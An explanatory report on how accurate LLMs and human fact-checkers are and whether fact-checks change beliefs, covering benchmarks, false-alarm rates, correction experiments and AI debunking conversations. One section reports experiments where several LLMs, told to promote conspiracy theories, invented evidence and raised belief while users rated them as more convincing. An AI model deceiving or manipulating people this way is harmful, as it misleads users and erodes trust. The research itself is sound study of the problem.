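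The best recent evidence on new claims comes from Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*. They add 1,000 claims to their test every quarter, many with images or videos, and bar the models from using evidence published after the claim appeared. The table gives the share of claims from the first quarter of 2026 that each model correctly classed as sound, unsound or undecided:

| Model | Without search | With search |
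|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% | 50.2% |

Half of the claims were unsound, so a program that labelled every claim false would score about 50%, the same as Llama with search. The gap between the top two scores is well within the margin of error. Two specialised fact-checking systems built on these models did no better than the best models alone.

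Rothermel and colleagues prefer a score that works like the Brier score. Claude clearly did best on it, scoring 0.18. A model would get the same score by reversing the verdict on one claim in 22 and getting the rest exactly right. They consider 0.1 acceptable, and no model scored that low. Every company with a model in the top half of the table has since released a stronger one, so the current error rate is probably lower.

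The sound claims are a weak point of this test. Only about 0.3% of the published fact-checks in the archive yielded a sound claim, so Rothermel and colleagues had LLMs rewrite false claims as true ones. Human reviewers found problems with only about 5% of the claims, but the rewritten claims may still differ from the true things people ordinarily say.

An accuracy figure can also hide how often a model declines to answer. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. The 73% must refer to the claims it did answer, so it gave a correct verdict on only about 42% of the total. Declining to answer is often sensible, but comparing two systems requires knowing both how accurate they are and how often they decline.

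### What fact-checking organisations use it for

Professional fact-checkers mostly use software to find claims and leave the verdicts to people. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes a search tool that shows what a person has said recently, or who has discussed a topic. When staff find a misleading and potentially harmful claim, they research it and write the article themselves. The software then alerts them when somebody repeats the claim.

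More than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use the tools daily, according to Full Fact. The tools can also follow live events. The newsletter News Machines reports that they monitored an hours-long presidential debate in Liberia.

This division of labour suits the technology, because a mistake in the search for claims wastes a few minutes of a journalist's time, while a mistaken verdict could mislead readers. It also means that automation still depends on people to write fact-checks, and they may be writing fewer. The conservative site The Dispatch, for example, vowed to continue after Meta ended its American programme, but Ryan found that its fact-check section had published only one piece since October 2025.

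### When professionals disagree

Most of these accuracy figures treat a professional fact-checker's verdict as the right answer. But Snopes rated the pay claim "false", while PolitiFact rated a slightly different wording "mostly false" because of the office budgets. A program that answers "false" would therefore be counted as correct if scored against Snopes but wrong if scored against PolitiFact.

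Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that only one statement in ten had been through both. The two did fairly well on outright truths and falsehoods, but agreed less in the ambiguous middle of the scale. An abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa is

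(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two raters would agree on 40% of statements by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.52 means that they actually agree on about 71%.

Lee and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They found 749 claims that Snopes and PolitiFact had both checked between 2016 and 2022, of which 521 (70%) had identical ratings. They then read through the other 228:

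| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| The sites use different rating scales | 98 |
| The sites focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims weren't really the same | 57 |
| Snopes couldn't settle the claim, but PolitiFact did | 13 |
| The verdicts conflicted | 1 |

It seems right to exclude the 57 false matches and probably the 98 differences of scale. Of the remaining 594 claims, the two sites gave the same rating to 521, or 88%. The 59 differences of focus are harder to dismiss. In one of them, the pay claim, readers of the two sites would have come away with somewhat different impressions. Still, hardly any of these disagreements were about whether a claim was basically true or false.

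Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found the same pattern in Donald Trump's statements as president. PolitiFact and The Washington Post agreed only moderately on how bad a false statement was (a correlation of 0.45), but they almost never gave opposite verdicts. Only one of 64 statements that PolitiFact called true or mostly true appeared in the Post's database of false and misleading claims. However, the database left out statements that the Post judged to be true, so it can't show whether the Post had cleared any of the 23% of statements that PolitiFact called false or half true but the database didn't contain.

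A fair test of software should therefore give full credit for separating true from false and treat the finer grades as matters of opinion. It also helps to compare the software with a second professional fact-checker. GPT-4o scored 0.90 on PolitiFact's six-point scale, about as close as Snopes came to PolitiFact even after generous adjustments, which is a sign that the model was copying.

### Bias in choosing claims and setting standards

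Fact-checkers can favour one side by checking the other more often, even if all their verdicts are correct. Between January and Election Day in 2022, local fact-checkers in the United States checked more than 1,300 claims and left thousands more unchecked, according to Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*. The choice of which claims to check also affects the results, since 29% of Snopes's verdicts in Lee and colleagues' data were "true" or "mostly true", compared with 11% of PolitiFact's.

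Critics also complain that fact-checkers are stricter with some claims than with others. PolitiFact rated Trump's statement that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot false, but gave "half true" to Joe Biden's statement that people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you". Taken literally, both statements were absolute and wrong. PolitiFact's defenders can reasonably argue that "whatsoever" calls for a literal reading, but a fact-checker with the opposite sympathies could have defended the opposite ratings equally well.

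Fact-checkers reply that they choose claims for their importance and don't try to draw a representative sample. PolitiFact asks, among other things, whether a statement sounds wrong and whether people are likely to repeat it, and FactCheck.org usually drops a claim that turns out to be true. On strictness, Bill Adair, who devised PolitiFact's scale, told Poynter (2017) that "Ratings aren't perfect" but defended their use. The studies of agreement support the fact-checkers on individual verdicts, but they can't settle the complaint about selection, because several organisations could agree on every verdict and still neglect the same kinds of claims.

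Because PolitiFact looks for statements that sound wrong, its report cards also say little about how often a politician is wrong.

Software could check everything, so nobody would have to choose which claims to check. Whoever writes the program's instructions would still decide how strict it is, including how literally to interpret a statement and how much confidence a "false" rating requires. But the program can apply the same instructions to both parties, and outsiders can test whether it does.

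### Why checking everything produces so many false alarms

A fact-checking program can be right 90% of the time and still be wrong about half the claims it labels "false". Suppose that one claim in ten is false, and the program is equally accurate on true and false claims. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are false, and the program labels 90 of those "false". It also gets 10% of the 900 true claims wrong, which adds another 90 "false" labels. Half of its 180 "false" labels are therefore mistakes.

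Let b be the share of claims that are false, s the share of false claims that the program catches, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The share of "false" labels that are correct is

bs ÷ (bs + (1 − b)f)

With few false claims, the second term in the denominator dominates, however good the program is at catching lies.

Real error rates can make this much worse. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The model caught 91% of the false and mostly false claims, but it also flagged 34% of the true and mostly true ones. The table shows how often a "false" label would be correct at different base rates:

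| Share of claims that are false | Right 90% of the time | Right 99% of the time | GPT-5.4's rates in this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% | 23% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 73% |
| 91% (the PolitiFact claims tested) | 99% | 99.9% | 96% |

GPT-5.4 appears very accurate on PolitiFact's claims because nearly all of them are false. With the same error rates, it would perform very badly on a social network where one post in ten is false. It would probably wrongly flag a far smaller share of ordinary true statements as false, because the true claims that PolitiFact checks tend to sound wrong, but a test made up mostly of false claims can't show how much smaller. Some models in the VeriTaS test also leaned towards calling claims unsound. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error was about five times as large on sound claims as on unsound ones, although Claude Opus 4.6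 didn't lean this way.

A platform that wants to label every post automatically therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose one post in ten is false and the program catches 90% of them. For 95% of its labels to be correct, it can wrongly flag only about one in 190 true posts. The platform could get closer to that rate by labelling only the posts the program rates most likely to be false, though it would then miss more false ones. It could also label only repeats of claims that people have already debunked, since nearly all of those are false.

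The same program isn't accurate enough for publishing verdicts, but it would be very useful to a journalist deciding which claims to check. She could find 90 of the 100 false claims by reading the 180 it flagged instead of all 1,000.

### Breaking news and other hard cases

LLMs do worst on events that happened after their training. In the VeriTaS test, the average error of models without search rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8 for claims made after their training data ended, which is not much better than never committing to an answer. Search helps only once somebody has published reliable evidence. For example, in April 2021 Snopes rated a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack "unproven", and PolitiFact rated it "false" three days later.

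On the first day, the right verdict was "unproven," which fact-checking programs are bad at giving. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

Two tests of chatbots in August 2026 had quite different results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots repeated false claims about faked images, wars and the royal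 family, both before and after it published fact-checks of them. The tests used different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a result depends on which falsehoods the tester picks.

Literally true statements can also mislead. Someone could have said in 2022 that "Congress voted to give itself more money". That was true of office budgets, but most listeners would have thought of salaries. To label the claim misleading, a program has to predict what the audience will infer, which varies between audiences. VeriTaS scores missing context separately from truth, which is better than combining them in one label. A sentence explaining that the money was for offices would probably help readers more than any label.

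A model's political slant is harder to detect. DeVerna and colleagues found that GPT-4o with search tended to cite reliable sources with left-leaning audiences, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. They measured an audience's leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared the site on Twitter, so the result could reflect who shares reliable sites rather than a bias in the model. The pattern would still make many conservatives distrust the verdicts. The models in that study also saw who had made each claim, and may have judged some statements by the speaker's reputation. A simple test would be to submit the same claim under a Democrat's name and a Republican's, and count how often the verdict changes.

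Predictions don't fit the process, and Full Fact's software filters them out. If a commentator says that Congress will raise its pay next year, a program can check whether there is a bill to do so and when the last raise was. If the program also labels the prediction "false", that label is itself a forecast and should be scored as one.

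## Whether people who see a fact-check change their beliefs

Researchers usually test whether fact-checks change beliefs by showing a false claim to two randomly chosen groups, adding a fact-check for one of them, and asking everyone how much they believe the claim. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in belief must be due to the fact-check. But the researchers pay people to take part, so these experiments measure how a fact-check affects people who are shown it, not how many people would have read it at home.

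### Fact-checks by people

Professional fact-checks make people's beliefs modestly more accurate on average. *Fact-Checking* (Walter and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 results from 20,963 people and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average person who saw a fact-check was more accurate than about 61% of the people who didn't, compared with 50% if fact-checks did nothing. The effect was weaker when fact-checks dealt with campaign statements, refuted only part of a claim, or used a "truth scale", as PolitiFact does. People's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge also weakened it considerably.

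*The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The researchers worked with local fact-checking organisations, according to George Washington University's *Fact Checks Curtail Misinformation Beliefs*. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, whereas seeing a false claim once raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points. Outside an experiment, however, people may see the same claim dozens of times.

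An American presidential election is a harder test, because people have strong reasons to defend their side. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments with 17,681 participants during the last two months of the 2020 campaign. The experiments used 21 widely shared false claims, mostly in their original form as posts, videos or fake news articles, along with PolitiFact's fact-checks of them. On a 100-point scale, the claims raised false belief by 4.3 points and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5. People who saw both ended up about 6 points below people who saw neither.

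Supporters of both parties became more accurate. They responded about equally to fact-checks of claims that suited Republicans, but Democrats responded more than Republicans to fact-checks of claims that suited Democrats. If people mainly resisted corrections that hurt their own side, we would expect Democrats to have responded less than Republicans to those. Coppock and colleagues suggest that Democrats may trust PolitiFact more, or that Republicans had already seen more of the false claims.

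The effects fade. In the 2020 experiments, about two-thirds of the effect remained after one week, and half remained after more than two weeks. Porter and Wood contacted participants again in three of their four countries, and about 40% of the effect remained after two weeks. Coppock and colleagues cite a study in the United States and Britain in which corrections about COVID-19 had no lasting effect. A politician who repeats a claim every week therefore has an advantage over a fact-checker who publishes once, unless somebody repeats the fact-check.

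### The backfire effect

For some years many researchers feared that fact-checks would strengthen the false beliefs they were meant to correct, largely because of an experiment by Nyhan and Reifler. *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes the experiment, in which participants read a news article quoting President Bush in a way that implied Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added an official report's finding that there were none. Conservatives who read this correction believed more strongly that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who didn't.

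*Processing political misinformation* reports that this 2005 result disappeared when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test in 2006. The paper's own two experiments also found no backfire. Wood and Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues and found no backfire, and Coppock and colleagues found none in 24 tests during the 2020 campaign. An individual may still react badly to a fact-check, but there is little reason to expect a whole group to do so.

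Another worry was that fact-checks spread false claims to people who had never heard them, and who might later remember the claim but forget that it was false. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* tested this by showing some participants only the fact-checks. Immediately afterwards, they rated the false claims at 2.37, compared with 4.29 among people who had seen neither claim nor fact-check. After a delay, their rating rose to 3.99, which was not clearly different from 4.29, so the fact-checks had lost most of their effect but had not increased belief in the claims.

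More commonly, corrections work only partly, and people keep using a false claim in their reasoning after a correction. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* calls this the "continued influence effect".

### Accepting the correction and keeping the politician

In 2016 Trump's supporters accepted corrections of his claims without thinking any less of him. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues ran two experiments during that year's campaign, reported in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*. The first used his convention speech, in which he said crime was rising. A control group read about birdwatching, a second group read a news article about the speech, and a third read the same article with FBI figures showing that crime had fallen for decades. Two more groups read the article with the figures and a reply from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort.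 He disputed the figures in both versions of the reply, and in one he also suggested that nobody could trust the FBI because it hadn't recommended charges against Hillary Clinton.

The fact-check made beliefs about crime more accurate, even among Trump's supporters and even with Manafort's reply attached. The second experiment, held on the night of a presidential debate, tested a correction of what Trump had implied about jobs in Michigan and Ohio. His supporters' beliefs again became more accurate. Neither experiment changed how supporters of either candidate viewed Trump or Clinton.

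Coppock and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that fact-checks changed people's feelings about the politicians and groups involved by less than a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. A review chapter, *Is Resistance Futile*, concludes that there is still limited evidence that more accurate beliefs affect people's preferences or behaviour. In the abortion experiments in *The Reputational Penalty*, however, fact-checks did lower opinions of the politicians.

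Voters can rationally keep supporting a politician after seeing a fact-check. They may want lower taxes and fewer immigrants whatever the crime rate is, and may have already assumed that Trump exaggerates. One false statement is also weak evidence about a politician they have watched for years. A scorecard with 200 graded statements would be stronger evidence, but these experiments tested only single fact-checks, so they can't show whether voters would respond to a scorecard.

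### An early test of AI fact-checks

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another group said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, some could click a button to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, and some saw fact-checks by people.

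The outcome was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed (or would share) minus the share of false ones. The table shows the change compared with people who saw only headlines, in percentage points:

| Fact-check | Belief | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, always shown | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT, shown on request | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Written by people | +18.1 | +9.0 |

The differences for ChatGPT's fact-checks could all easily be due to chance, unlike those for human fact-checks. ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but only three of the 20 true ones true. It labeled four of the true headlines false and gave an uncertain answer for the other 13.

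When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, the share of people who believed it fell by 12.8 percentage points. When it gave an uncertain answer about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points, perhaps because people took "it is possible" as mild support.

With the human fact-checks, by contrast, 15.6 of the 18.1 points came from raising belief in true headlines. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. It found that people already distinguish true news from false quite well, and are better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. This leaves more room for improvement on true news, so a fact-checker that can't confirm true stories misses most of the possible gain. DeVerna and colleagues' experiment compares accurate fact-checks with inaccurate ones at least as much as it compares people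 with machines.

Participants who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that it had correctly called false. This doesn't show that the fact-checks made them believe the headlines, because they may have clicked mostly on headlines they already found believable.

### Chatbots with a political slant

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two much better fact-checkers, chatbots that ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and could search the web. One cited left-leaning outlets and had instructions to reflect a left-wing ideology, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Each began its answers with "true", "false" or "unverifiable" and cited at least three sources, including a fact-checking site where possible.

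The 705 American participants each rated their trust in eight recent political headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and then rated it again. In the first experiment they used both chatbots, for four headlines each, and in the second they chose one and kept it. The verdicts were right between 80% and 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true. The table shows the average change in trust:

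| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, in each case by at least most of a point. Incorrect verdicts had the opposite effect, and they lowered trust in true headlines by about as much as correct verdicts raised it.

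The chatbots' slant made little difference. Most participants noticed it, but a liberal who asked the right-wing chatbot about a false headline lost as much trust in the headline as one who asked the left-wing chatbot. The exception was in the first experiment, where trust in true headlines that favoured the other side rose less if the participant also saw the chatbot as politically distant. Both chatbots were usually right and cited fact-checkers, so the results don't show what happens when a slanted chatbot gets its facts from one side only and is wrong most of the time.

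### Why the two tests disagree

ChatGPT 3.5's poor verdicts could explain a good part of the difference. If every verdict changed trust by the averages in He and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that was right 87% of the time and otherwise wrong would widen the gap in trust between true and false headlines by 1.3 points. One with ChatGPT 3.5's record would widen it by only 0.3. With the averages from the second experiment, the gap would widen by 1.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. ChatGPT 3.5 does better in the second calculation because "unverifiable" verdicts slightly raised trust in true headlines in that experiment, and ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about most true headlines.

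That leaves some of the difference unexplained, since even ChatGPT 3.5 should have helped a little. He and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. Their chatbots could search the web and had instructions for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and their participants could question the chatbot instead of reading a fixed text.

The design probably also made the newer chatbots look more persuasive. Participants had to ask at least one question about each headline before rating it again, while DeVerna and colleagues' participants could skip the text under a headline. People who have to ask a question are more likely to read the answer, and the average includes people who would never have asked one at home. Participants who rate the same headline just before and just after a fact-check may also think they are expected to change their rating, and no group rated the headlines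 twice without a chatbot. DeVerna and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different people.

The false headlines in the newer study came from sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which the chatbots could often find and cite. A journalist's work may often have been what persuaded people, so the study shows less about claims that nobody has checked.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

When a mistaken warning makes people trust accurate news less, researchers call it the "tainted truth" effect. This effect can outweigh the good that a fact-checking program does. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, the program that was right 90% of the time put 90 of its 180 "false" labels on true claims. If a platform showed only those "false" labels, and each had the effect that He and colleagues measured in their first experiment, the false claims would lose 70 points of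 trust in total and the true claims would lose 86. Showing "true" labels as well would more than make up for the true claims' loss, because 810 of them would get one.

Missing labels cause the opposite problem, the "implied truth" effect. When some false headlines carry warnings, people may assume that someone has checked the rest and found them accurate. Whether this is a mistake depends on how many claims the fact-checker covers. If the program above checks all 1,000 claims, only 10 of the 820 without a "false" label are false, or 1.2%, so a missing label is quite informative. If journalists have time to label only five of the 100 false claims, 95 of the remaining 995 are false, or 9.5%, barely below the 10% before any were labeled.

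A platform can reduce the confusion by also marking the true items it has checked. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, who described the implied truth effect in 2020, found that it disappeared when some true headlines carried a "verified" mark.

Warnings can also make people more suspicious of true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, who used a realistic imitation of a social media site and then rated true and false claims. Widely used remedies for misinformation lowered belief in both. Researchers who test only false claims would therefore see these remedies as a success.

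### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. An LLM summarised the belief in a sentence, and participants rated how confident they were that it was true. The LLM then argued against it over several rounds, answering the reasons they had given. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, and the effect was still there two months later. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis which found that other methods of debunking conspiracy theories typically reduce belief modestly.

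Measuring the effects in standard deviations exaggerates the contrast with ordinary fact-checks. These studies include only people who rate their theory at 50 or more out of 100, so the starting ratings vary little and a given change in points equals more standard deviations. In points, the follow-up experiments described below lowered belief by 11 to 15 out of 100, while PolitiFact's articles lowered it by 10.5 in 2020. The conversations still seem more impressive, because they changed beliefs that people had named as their own and rated about 80 out of 100.

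Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time. The first of their two experiments had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
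| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly worse than the standard one. In that version, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy for victims, which did little to change beliefs. The experiment would probably have missed differences smaller than about six points, so friendliness or length may still have a small effect.

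The second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, compared a conversation with a single message that answered the participant's own reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message, and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. The single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. This is encouraging for automated fact-checking because a reader is much more likely to accept one reply than a debate.

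Most people still believed their theory after the conversation. Average belief was 66 out of 100, and 23% of those who had started on the "true" side of the scale finished on the "false" side. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even among those with little trust in it, belief fell by about 11 points more than among comparable people who had talked about something else.

### When little is known yet

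Evidence is scarcest just after a shocking event, when conspiracy theories spread fastest. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covered 472 people who held conspiratorial views of the first event and 1,042 who held such views of the second. Some talked to a Google Gemini model that argued against their theory, some read a list of 15 checked facts, and some had an unrelated chat.

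The debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with the irrelevant chat. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list itself lowered belief by only about one point. In *Just the Facts*, a single personal message worked nearly as well as a conversation, so answering the reason a person gives for a belief may be what matters. A standard fact-check usually can't do this, because its author doesn't know who will read it.

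Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts and more on pointing out how much was still unknown. Reminding people of this is reasonable, but it would also lower belief in a real conspiracy in the first week after the event. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly told people that he had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death.

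Costello, Rabb and colleagues later asked the same people about new events. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth about a second assassination attempt. But the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting a few weeks later. The first result comes from only 270 returning participants, so the evidence that debunking one theory protects people against the next is weak.

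### Persuading people of false theories

The same method works in reverse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned an LLM to argue for it or against it. About 91% of the theories were false. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale:

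| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

All these models were allowed to invent evidence, except the version of GPT-4o that was instructed to be accurate. GPT-5.2 was also allowed to, but when told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and people's belief in it fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, though most of the models tested didn't.

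Participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking AI's, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the misleading one. A company that relied on users' ratings would therefore get no warning that its chatbot was spreading falsehoods.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the harm, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory. The remaining third is harder to deal with. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations with ordinary GPT-4o, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points, because the model selected facts and left out their context. Software that checks one claim at a time would rate most of those facts as true.

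A correction undid the damage. After the first experiment, the AI told people it had misled them and rebutted its own false claims, and belief fell to about six points below where it had started. The conditions were unusually favourable because the correction came immediately and from the source of the falsehood, and someone who uses a dishonest chatbot at home won't get such a correction.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of their theory by 24 percentage points. When Claude and Grok promoted the theory, that share rose by about 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. Yet these conversations had changed private belief at least as much as debunking did.

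### AI, professional and crowd labels

These results suggest that a fact-check's content matters more than its source. In a version of the conspiracy experiment cited by Costello and colleagues, participants thought they were talking to a human expert, and their belief fell by a similar amount. Research cited by He and colleagues shows that warning labels from professional fact-checkers work even on people who distrust fact-checkers.

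The source of a label does seem to matter for some groups. Another study that He and colleagues cite found that, among people with little trust in news organisations, labels from an AI lowered trust in the labelled news more than labels from other sources did. Hegemann found something similar in an experiment at the London School of Economics with 1,450 Republicans. They scrolled through an imitation social media feed in which invented users endorsed real statements by Trump, most of them false. Some posts carried a label from an AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes.

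Only AI labels reliably reduced engagement with the false posts. Labels from independent fact-checkers made no reliable difference, and Community Notes reduced engagement in the main analysis but not in all the checks on it. The effects were small. Across all labels, engagement with misleading posts fell from 57.5% to 55.7%.

The experiment also didn't measure what people believed. It counted reactions, reposts and comments as engagement, so a comment saying Trump was wrong would count the same as an approving repost. Republicans' greater responsiveness to AI may not last. Hegemann notes that in a 2020 study AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information, and their opinion of AI could change again if they come to see it as partisan.

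## Who sees fact-checks and who asks for them

Researchers who test fact-checks choose who sees them, so their experiments can't measure how many people would see one in everyday life. Outside the laboratory, a correction's effect also depends on its reach, meaning what share of the people who have heard or believe the claim see the correction.

In a hypothetical example, a correction lowers its readers' belief in a false claim by 10 points on a 100-point scale, roughly what PolitiFact's articles achieved in the 2020 experiments. If 5% of the people who believe the claim see the correction, average belief among all believers falls by half a point. A more persuasive correction wouldn't help much. If believers start at 70, even a correction that took every reader's belief to zero would lower the average by only 3.5 points if the same 5% saw it. The 10-point correction would lower the average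 by 5 points if half of the believers saw it.

This example assumes that the 5% respond like everybody else, which may be wrong. People who look for a fact-check may already doubt the claim, so that reading one lowers their belief less, or they may be unusually willing to change their minds. An experiment that assigns fact-checks at random measures the average effect across people who would have looked for one and people who wouldn't.

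### What people read about election fraud

In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied who sees corrections by using browsing records from volunteers on the polling company YouGov's panels. They used these records instead of survey answers because, they warn, people vastly overstate their news consumption in surveys. They focused on the false claim that fraud was widespread in the 2020 American election, a claim many of Donald Trump's supporters still believed two years later.

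They first checked whether people resist corrections of this claim. In January 2021 they surveyed 3,847 people, about half of whom read a shortened Associated Press fact-check of five of Trump's claims. Everyone then rated three true and three false statements about fraud from 1 to 4. The fact-check lowered average belief in the false statements by 0.20 and raised belief in the true ones by 0.12. It helped people tell true statements from false ones at every level of approval of Trump, and even among people who thought Joe Biden hadn't really won.

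The browsing records cover 1,596 people from mid-September 2020 to late January 2021. An LLM read the articles they had opened, picked out those about election fraud, and judged how far each one challenged the fraud claims with facts and evidence. The table gives averages per person, except in the bottom row:

| | Biden supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on any subject | 650 | 668 |
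| Articles about election fraud | 33 | 18 |
| Articles challenging fraud claims | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| Articles not questioning them at all | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| Share who saw at least one challenging article | 45% | 36% |

The two groups read about the same amount of news, but Trump supporters saw only a quarter as many articles that challenged the fraud claims. Most of these articles were ordinary news reports and hardly any were formal fact-checks, so sites such as PolitiFact reached even fewer people than the table suggests.

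The averages exaggerate the difference between typical supporters, because a few people read dozens or hundreds of these articles. The median Biden supporter saw two articles about fraud of any kind, and the median Trump supporter saw none. Most people in both groups saw nothing that seriously challenged the claims. Among those who saw at least one challenging article, Biden supporters averaged about 32 and Trump supporters about 10. The two groups were therefore in fairly similar positions if one article is enough to correct somebody, but Biden supporters had a large advantage if it takes many.

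About half of the Trump supporters in the records opened no article about the fraud claims, and only 24% saw more articles that accepted the claims than articles that challenged them.

### Avoiding the topic or choosing other outlets

Trump supporters might have seen fewer articles challenging the claims because they skipped the topic, read outlets that seldom challenged the claims, or picked the less critical articles within each outlet. Lavigne and colleagues tested these explanations by shuffling the data and measuring how much of the gap between the two groups remained.

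To test for topic avoidance, they kept each person's outlets and total number of articles the same, but randomly reassigned which articles within each outlet were about fraud, which removed any partisan difference in interest in the topic. To test the choice of outlet, they swapped blocks of fraud articles between outlets, so that someone who had read ten in The Washington Post might instead get ten from Fox News. To test the choice of article, they kept the outlets the same and shuffled which of each outlet's fraud articles were challenging. They ran each test 5,000 times.

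Topic avoidance and choice of outlet explained most of the gap, rather than the choice of friendlier articles within an outlet. Supporters of both candidates saw a fairly similar mix of fraud coverage when they read the same outlet.

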